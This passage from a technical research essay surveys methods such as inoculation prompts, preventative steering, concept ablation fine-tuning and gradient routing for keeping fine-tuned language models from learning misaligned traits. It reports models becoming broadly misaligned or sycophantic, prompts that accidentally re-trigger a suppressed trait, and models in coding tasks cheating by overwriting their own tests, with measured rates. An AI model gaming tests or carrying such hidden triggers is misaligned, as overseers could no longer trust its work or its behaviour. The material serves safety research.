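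Restoring the malicious prompt also brought back the bad medical advice. The model's score for closeness to the training answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.048 to 0.787, slightly above the undefended model's 0.765. This result needs the same control as the misalignment score, because a malicious prompt could make an untrained model give bad medical advice too.

Another test added after the main results used prompts that were in none of the models' training data. When prompted with five unrelated statements of fact, the neutral-fact model gave misaligned answers 17% to 25% of the time, about as often as with its own training prompts. An instruction had no such effect, so the model may have learned to respond to factual statements in general, but the researcher tested only one instruction. The untouched model gave no misaligned answers under any of these prompts, and the malicious-prompt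 model gave them at most 0.3% of the time under those it was tested with.

The study therefore gives good evidence that a meaningless prompt can leave an accidental trigger, but much weaker evidence that a malicious prompt does. The GPT-4.1 results from Dubiński and colleagues are stronger evidence that malicious prompts do, because benign prompts triggered their models but did not affect the controls. The two studies used different models and data, so the risk may depend on both.

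### From prompts to vectors

Some of this evidence should also apply to vectors. When a vector is present in every training example, training doesn't constrain how the model behaves without it, just as with a fixed prompt. Changing the system prompt also lowered the evil scores of steered and inoculated models by similar amounts, 28.5 and 30.4 points. So if the cue is some other part of the training context, steering seems to offer no special protection from it.

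Riché and colleagues found that prompts could accidentally bring back an inoculated trait by negating the inoculation prompt, copying its structure or sharing its keywords. A steering vector has no wording to negate or copy. Their own method, which uses a frozen adapter instead of a prompt to supply the trait, left fewer and much weaker triggers, but a variant with gates that adjust both adapters according to the input left several. This is only indirect evidence about vectors, because an adapter can do things that a fixed vector cannot.

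A user of a deployed model can't normally add a vector, so a trigger would have to be a prompt that puts the model in a similar state. Kwon and colleagues provide a way to look for such prompts. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token over the inoculated training examples, then measured how similar each test prompt's activations were to this average. For broad misalignment, the rank correlation between activation similarity and misbehaviour was 0.89 on a 7B model and 0.77 on a 14B model. The correlations for text similarity were 0.67 and 0.51. For writing in capitals, the correlations for activation similarity were 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation.

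For a steered model, the average would come from training examples with the vector on. A developer could rank candidate prompts by their similarity to that average and test the closest ones first. Kwon and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, so high similarity is a reason to test a prompt, not proof that it is a trigger.

A prompt that closely matches the steering used in training may be hard to find because the coefficient was so large. Even a prompt that made the model thoroughly evil would move it only about half as far along the vector as steering at c = 2 did in training. A partial match could still trigger a partial response. The tests that restored a prompt or a vector in steered models are mildly reassuring, but the restored vector was too weak for them to be conclusive.

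Anyone with a copy of the weights can add the vector directly. That person could steer the starting model just as easily, so the added risk is only what the trained model does beyond what the starting model does under the same vector.

### A test sequence

The following tests use the trained weights with the vector off. The starting and undefended models should answer the same questions under every prompt.

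1. **The training system prompt.** This gives the score for the context most like training.
2. **Unrelated system prompts.** These should include an empty prompt, several instructions and several statements of fact, since the form of the prompt mattered in the forum study.
3. **Paraphrases of the training context.** The developer rewords the system prompt, puts test questions in the format of the training data, and moves them into its subject area. If training also used an inoculation prompt, this group should include versions with a similar form and with the opposite meaning.
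4. **Requests for the trait.** Several requests of different strengths are better than one, because a strong request can push every model to the top of the scale and hide the differences between them.
5. **A harmless request of the same form.** This shows whether the trained model has become worse at following instructions in general.

For each prompt p, the main comparison is

S(trained, p) − S(starting, p)

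where S is the trait score. If the two models score about the same with no special prompt, a large positive difference under p points to a learned cue. In the forum study, the difference was 22.4 percentage points for the neutral facts and −2.9 for the malicious prompt.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The trait rises only when the prompt requests it, and by as much as in the starting model | Obedience to the prompt |
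| The trait rises under unrelated prompts or paraphrases that leave the starting model unchanged | A learned cue |
| The trait falls under unrelated prompts, by more than in the undefended model | The remaining trait depends on the training context |
| The trained model scores below the starting model when the prompt requests the trait | An offset, more refusals, or worse instruction-following |
| The trained model matches the starting model under every prompt | Little learned, or a cue that these prompts don't contain |

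All of these readings are less certain when they rest on few prompts and answers. If a model gives no bad answers in 700 independent tries, its true rate under that prompt could still be about 0.4%. The choice of prompt can matter even more, as the sycophancy prompts showed, so each group in the sequence needs several prompts.

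## Blocking a direction, and training on the model's own outputs

Preventative steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so tokens still differ from one another along the trait direction and later layers can still read those differences. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced in July 2025, removes the direction during training instead. If u is a vector of length 1 along the unwanted direction, CAFT replaces each activation h with

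h' = h − (h · u)u

which sets the component along u to zero. At deployment the developer stops doing this, and the component returns.

As an invented example, take three tokens at different positions along u:

| During training | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Vector worth 4 added | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Direction ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the direction during training supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to learn it. Ablating it makes the direction useless for fitting the data, so anything the model learns has to rely on other directions.

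### What ablation prevented

The CAFT team found its directions in two ways. The first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the difference in activations between the starting model and a model already fine-tuned on the data. This version therefore requires fine-tuning a model without CAFT first. The second used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into many features, few of them active at once. In both cases, the team read the text that scored highest or lowest on each direction and chose the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts. Some of these responded to text about violence, crime or secrets.

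Their main test was emergent misalignment from code with security vulnerabilities. Ablating PCA directions during training reduced misaligned answers 18-fold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6-fold on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and the models still learned to write insecure code. The 18-fold figure may be too high, because the same write-up also gives 10-fold, and Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe the Qwen result as roughly tenfold in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

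Ablation might have worked only because it made the models learn less. To check, the team trained other models on fewer insecure examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of code vulnerability. Directions the researchers chose by reading also worked better than random directions or the top-ranked ones taken without reading.

They also tried multiple-choice tasks where every training example contained a misleading cue. In one, the model had to pick the grammatically correct pronoun, which always matched the stereotype for the person's profession. After ordinary training, models usually failed when the cue was reversed at test time. Ablating directions for gender and profession, or for the irrelevant topic in a second kind of task, raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. CAFT failed where the team could not isolate the concept,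 as when the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns. The team also warns that a model may learn the unwanted behaviour through directions that were not blocked, or generalise badly in a way nobody anticipated.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with directions taken from the model before any fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker. Since the response was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf then removed these directions while fine-tuning the model on bad advice:

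| Training on bad advice | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 27.7% |
| Persona directions ablated | 0.0% |
| Same number of random directions ablated | 27.5% |

But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, whereas the CAFT models kept writing insecure code. A model can write a vulnerable program without being reckless in general, but giving reckless medical or financial advice may already be part of the persona. Nadaf cautions that the narrow score comes from the same alignment rating as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned will lower it.

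Ablation reduced misalignment much less once the model had learned the behaviour. When Nadaf removed the same directions from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by only 36%. In a similar test, Drake and Eberstadt roughly halved it, from 21% to 10%. Nadaf also edited the finished weights so that they could no longer write along these directions, but the behaviour came back at the same steering dose as in the unedited model.

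### Zero is not neutral

Ablation can push activations toward the trait, as preventative steering does, because zero has no special meaning along a trait vector. Suppose ordinary answers have a component of −6 along the vector and trait answers have −2. Setting the component to zero moves an ordinary activation 6 units toward the trait. That is 1.5 times the 4-unit gap between the two kinds of answer, so ablation acts like steering with c = 1.5.

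This can happen with real trait vectors. In Grant and colleagues' runs, the starting model averaged −22.9 along the evil vector, and undefended training moved it up by 5.7. Setting that component to zero would move it about four times as far in the same direction. *Persona Vectors* suggests that this is why ablation is effective against evil and sycophancy.

A developer can remove the information without this push by setting the component to its average value instead of zero. The CAFT researchers replied that any constant works for their purpose, because a component that never varies can't carry information to later layers. They agreed, though, that the choice of constant can change what else the model needs to learn.

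In the two-direction example from the section on probes, holding the position along v at 0 made the weights learn all 10 units of the behaviour along w. If ablation happens to hold the position at a value that contributes 6 units, the weights need to learn only 4 along w. Blocking a direction stops the model from learning the trait along it, but the value at which the position is held affects how much of the trait the model learns along other directions.

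### Changed activations and blocked gradients

CAFT therefore has two effects. It changes the activations that later layers receive, and it stops the training signal from reaching earlier layers along u. The second effect follows from the first formula by the chain rule. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h', the gradient with respect to h is

g − (g · u)u

A researcher can use two variants to separate the effect of changing the activations from the effect of blocking part of the gradient. The first makes the same change to the activations but treats the subtracted part as a constant, so the full gradient g passes back. The second leaves the activations unchanged and removes only the gradient's component along u.

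After a reader asked whether CAFT was really just preventative steering, Helena Casademunt and her co-authors tried both variants on their two models. On one model, changing the activations while letting gradients through worked nearly as well as full CAFT. On the other, it left the model about as misaligned as ordinary fine-tuning did, while blocking only the gradients recovered most of full CAFT's effect there.

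The one-number model suggests why the first variant could go either way. Suppose the model starts at −6, and the data fit best at either −3 or 2:

| Version | Position during training | Deployed, best fit −3 | Deployed, best fit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Moves to the best fit | −3 | 2 |
| Full ablation | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Activations changed, gradients pass | 0 | Below −6 | Above −6 |
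| Only gradients blocked | −6 | −6 | −6 |

In the third row, the training position is 0 whatever the weights do. If the best fit is −3, then 0 is too far toward the trait, so the gradient pushes the weights away from the trait, as in preventative steering. If the best fit is 2, the gradient pushes the weights toward the trait. The push doesn't fade in either case as the weights move, because the operation keeps resetting the position to 0. It stops only when training ends or when the rest of the model has fitted the data some other way.

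The reader made the matching prediction that zero along the directions should lie toward misalignment in the model where changing the activations was enough, but not in the other. The simplest test is to ablate the directions in each starting model, without any training, and see whether its answers become more misaligned.

Blocking gradients worked on one CAFT model, but deleting the gradient along the evil vector left Grant and colleagues' undefended model almost as evil as before. The difference may come from how the directions were found. The PCA directions came from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, so training was going to change them. The evil vector came from prompts, and training may produce the same trait through other directions. Casademunt similarly argued that blocking gradients requires knowing which directions fine-tuning will use, whereas adding a vector could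 work with any direction that has a similar effect on behaviour.

Nadaf likewise removed the persona directions from the gradient of the weights, and misalignment barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.6%. This differs from blocking the gradient of the activations. It stops certain matrices from changing in a way that writes along u, but the gradient still passes through u to earlier layers, which can then change those matrices' inputs.

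### Subtracting is different from ablating

Subtracting a trait's vector during training can strengthen the trait, though one might expect it to act as a gentler form of ablation. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned every weight of a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misaligned persona during this training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, while random vectors of matched size left it at or below 24%. The result held across three training seeds.

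Compensation would produce this, because the weights learn to undo the subtraction. Under full ablation, earlier layers get no training signal to compensate, because changes to their output along u can't affect the loss through the ablated point.

Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the training data, arguing that removing a persona helps when it is a shortcut for a task that doesn't obviously involve harm, like insecure code, and backfires when harm is open and the persona is only part of a wider solution. However, Nadaf ablated a persona during training on openly bad advice, and misalignment disappeared. This makes the choice of operation a better explanation than the choice of data, although the two experiments also differ in model size and fine-tuning method.

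### When the model writes its own training text

In supervised fine-tuning, the training text stays the same whatever vector the researcher adds. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, a program or a judge rewards it, and the update makes highly rewarded text more likely. The researcher can add a vector while the model writes, while the algorithm computes the update, or during both.

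| Vector on | What the weights are left with |
|---|---|
| While generating | Whatever the reward favoured in the steered text, in a form that works without the vector |
| While computing the update | A fit to text in the vector's presence; if the text is fixed, often an offset against the vector |
| Both | Behaviour that earns reward with the vector on, with nothing to fix how the model behaves without it |

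Much of this work uses an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage, its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the update pushes a feature that every answer shares up and down by about equal amounts. If a researcher steers every answer toward cheerfulness by the same amount, GRPO will reinforce the cheerfulness only if the more cheerful answers in a group tend to earn higher rewards. Supervised training on the same answers would copy the cheerfulness into the weights regardless of reward, because it treats every answer as an example to imitate.

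*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by varying the steering coefficient within each group of answers. It steers the model only during generation, for example at −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and adds a reward bonus proportional to the coefficient. It then updates the unsteered model. In an invented example where all five answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the bonus equals the coefficient, the rewards run from 0.7 to 1.3 and the advantages from −1.41 to +1.41. The model learns to write what it wrote at the highest coefficient, but without the vector.

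They used this to teach habits such as giving more expert explanations or resisting misleading context, and they report better control of these habits than with other methods, with equal or higher accuracy. Here, steering toward a trait puts more of it into the weights, which is the opposite of what preventative steering does. If a developer applied the evil vector during generation instead of during the update, and the reward happened to favour evil answers, they would be training the model to be evil.

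### Suppressing the trait only while generating

Steering away from a trait during generation should give the model fewer bad examples to learn from. Wu and Tang compared this with changing the reward, in the coding task where models learned to rewrite their own tests. Their generation-time method removes the positive part of each activation along the shortcut direction while the model writes its attempts. The other methods leave generation alone and penalise suspicious attempts before the update. One uses Claude 4.5 Haiku as a judge, and two use the shortcut score. After training, they measured how often each model cheated when it had the chance:

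| Method | Cheating, Phi-4-mini | Cheating, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Suppression while generating | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Shortcut penalty, subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from the judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Shortcut penalty, multiplied into reward | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Wu and Tang explain the weak result for suppression by saying that the weights can still change in ways that bypass the blocked direction. An attempt that cheats despite the block still earns full reward, so the update reinforces whatever other mechanism produced the cheating.

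The two shortcut penalties use the same direction but differ greatly in strength. An earlier section gave the subtracted form. The multiplied form is

r' = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

for attempts whose score z is above the group average, where σ is the logistic function. Successful cheating earns 3.5 points, and honest code that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. For a cheating attempt one standard deviation above average:

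| Penalty | Reward left for cheating |
|---|---|
| Multiplied, α = 1 | 0.94 |
| Multiplied, α = 2 | −1.62 |
| Subtracted, α = 2 | 1.50 |

Only the middle setting makes this attempt worth less than failing honestly. That fits the results on Phi-4-mini, where raising α from 1 to 2 in the multiplied form cut cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%. So the advantage over suppression at generation depends on a penalty large enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The judge model did nearly as well without a direction, which suggests that much of the benefit came from changing the reward. Even so, the shortcut score worked well enough to replace the judge in this task, and it needed no calls to a second model.

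### Steering only the update, or both steps

The supervised runs by Chen and colleagues, which steer toward reference solutions, are the cleanest example of applying a vector during training updates and removing it afterwards. On a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 59.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 62.9% when they added the average vector during training, and 64.1% when they rotated activations toward a separate vector for each problem. Random vectors lowered accuracy to 54.8%, but those runs used a larger coefficient than the per-problem runs.

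Putting a vector back at test time removed the gain, the opposite of what we would expect if the weights had simply learned to compensate for the vector they trained with. But the training loss measures how well the model predicts the next word of a reference solution, while at test time the model has to continue its own text. A fixed vector also can't recreate the per-problem vectors used in training, because those come from the reference solutions. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues use the vector to adjust the advantages of wrong answers instead of adding it to the activations, so the model can still learn from a group in which every answer failed.

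There is a close parallel in text for help that is present in both steps. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, studied QUESTA, an existing method that makes hard maths problems easier by adding the first half of the solution to the question. The model writes its answers with this hint, and the update uses the hinted question too. When they removed the hint, even on the training problems, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight tries fell by 27.34% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.83% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

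Some of that drop would occur even without learned dependence, because half a solution would also help the starting model. Isolating the learned part requires testing the starting model with and without the hint. A steering vector carries no information about the particular problem, so removing it should cause a smaller drop.

Le and colleagues deal with the mismatch by keeping a steering vector on at deployment. They first train the vector to imitate the hint's effect on the model, then train the weights without the vector on both hinted and plain questions. Averaged over their benchmarks, this method raised the share of problems solved within eight tries by 2.60% and 2.21% on the two models. A developer who wants to remove the vector could also run some of the training without it, so that the loss depends partly on how the model behaves when the vector is off.

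### Routing gradients with a steering vector

Developers can also use a vector to choose which weights an update changes. In gradient routing, a model trains with two adapters. Updates from examples flagged as suspicious go to one adapter, which the developer deletes before deployment. Developers hope this adapter will also absorb bad behaviour from unflagged examples, because it is already learning such behaviour from the flagged ones.

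*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a monitor to flag cheating. In its tests, penalising or filtering out flagged attempts still left plenty of the kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. With gradient routing, the model kept cheating openly during training, but after the researchers removed the adapter, undetectable cheating was no more common than in the original model.

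A July 2026 study asked whether a steering vector could replace the monitor. The researcher trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite its tests, and built a vector from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions. Attempts that matched the vector sent their updates to the disposable adapter. These are the cheating rates after deleting it:

| Vector used for routing | Cheating at deployment |
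|---|---|
| Cheating against honest solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

The vector about vampires and werewolves was a placebo that had nothing to do with code, yet it worked perfectly. The researcher traced this to a time-saving shortcut in the set-up. Each early batch included about four cheating solutions written by a different model, but no honest solutions from that model. The router therefore only had to distinguish the other model's writing from Qwen's, and almost any meaningful direction could do that.

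Without the shortcut, the vectors were poor at detecting cheating. The researcher scored them on a measure that combines precision and recall but favours precision, with a maximum of 1. No vector made without labels scored above 0.5. When the researcher compared gradients instead of activations, the placebo scored 0.37, more than a vector from handwritten pairs of cheating and honest code (0.19).

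The study then dropped the router and used the vector only to set the two adapters' starting weights, so that one would learn to cheat faster. The trained model cheated at a rate of 0.529, and deleting that adapter cut this to 0.195. Starting the adapters with the signs reversed gave about 0.22. Evaluations used 32 prompts, so the gap between 0.195 and 0.22 amounts to less than one answer.

### What a placebo vector can rule out

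The first and third rows of the study's routing table, reported alone, would have looked like evidence that the cheating direction was special. A random vector is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost orthogonal to nearly everything the model represents, whereas any vector built from contrasting text lies along features the model uses. In this study, the two meaningful vectors, unlike the random one, also lay in the part of the space that the adapters could use.

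The same gap affects some of the stronger results on ablation. Nadaf's random directions matched the persona directions in number but not in how much of the model's activity they carried. Removing an equally active set of directions for something else, such as writing style, would show whether the persona itself mattered. The CAFT paper came closer to such a test. It also ablated top-ranked directions selected without checking what they represented. Fine-tuning had changed these directions a lot, but ablating them worked less well.

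Grant and colleagues' sycophancy vector, equal in length to the evil vector, was a meaningful control for preventative steering. It gave almost no protection against evil, but the evil vector partly protected against sycophancy, so the ranking might differ on other data.
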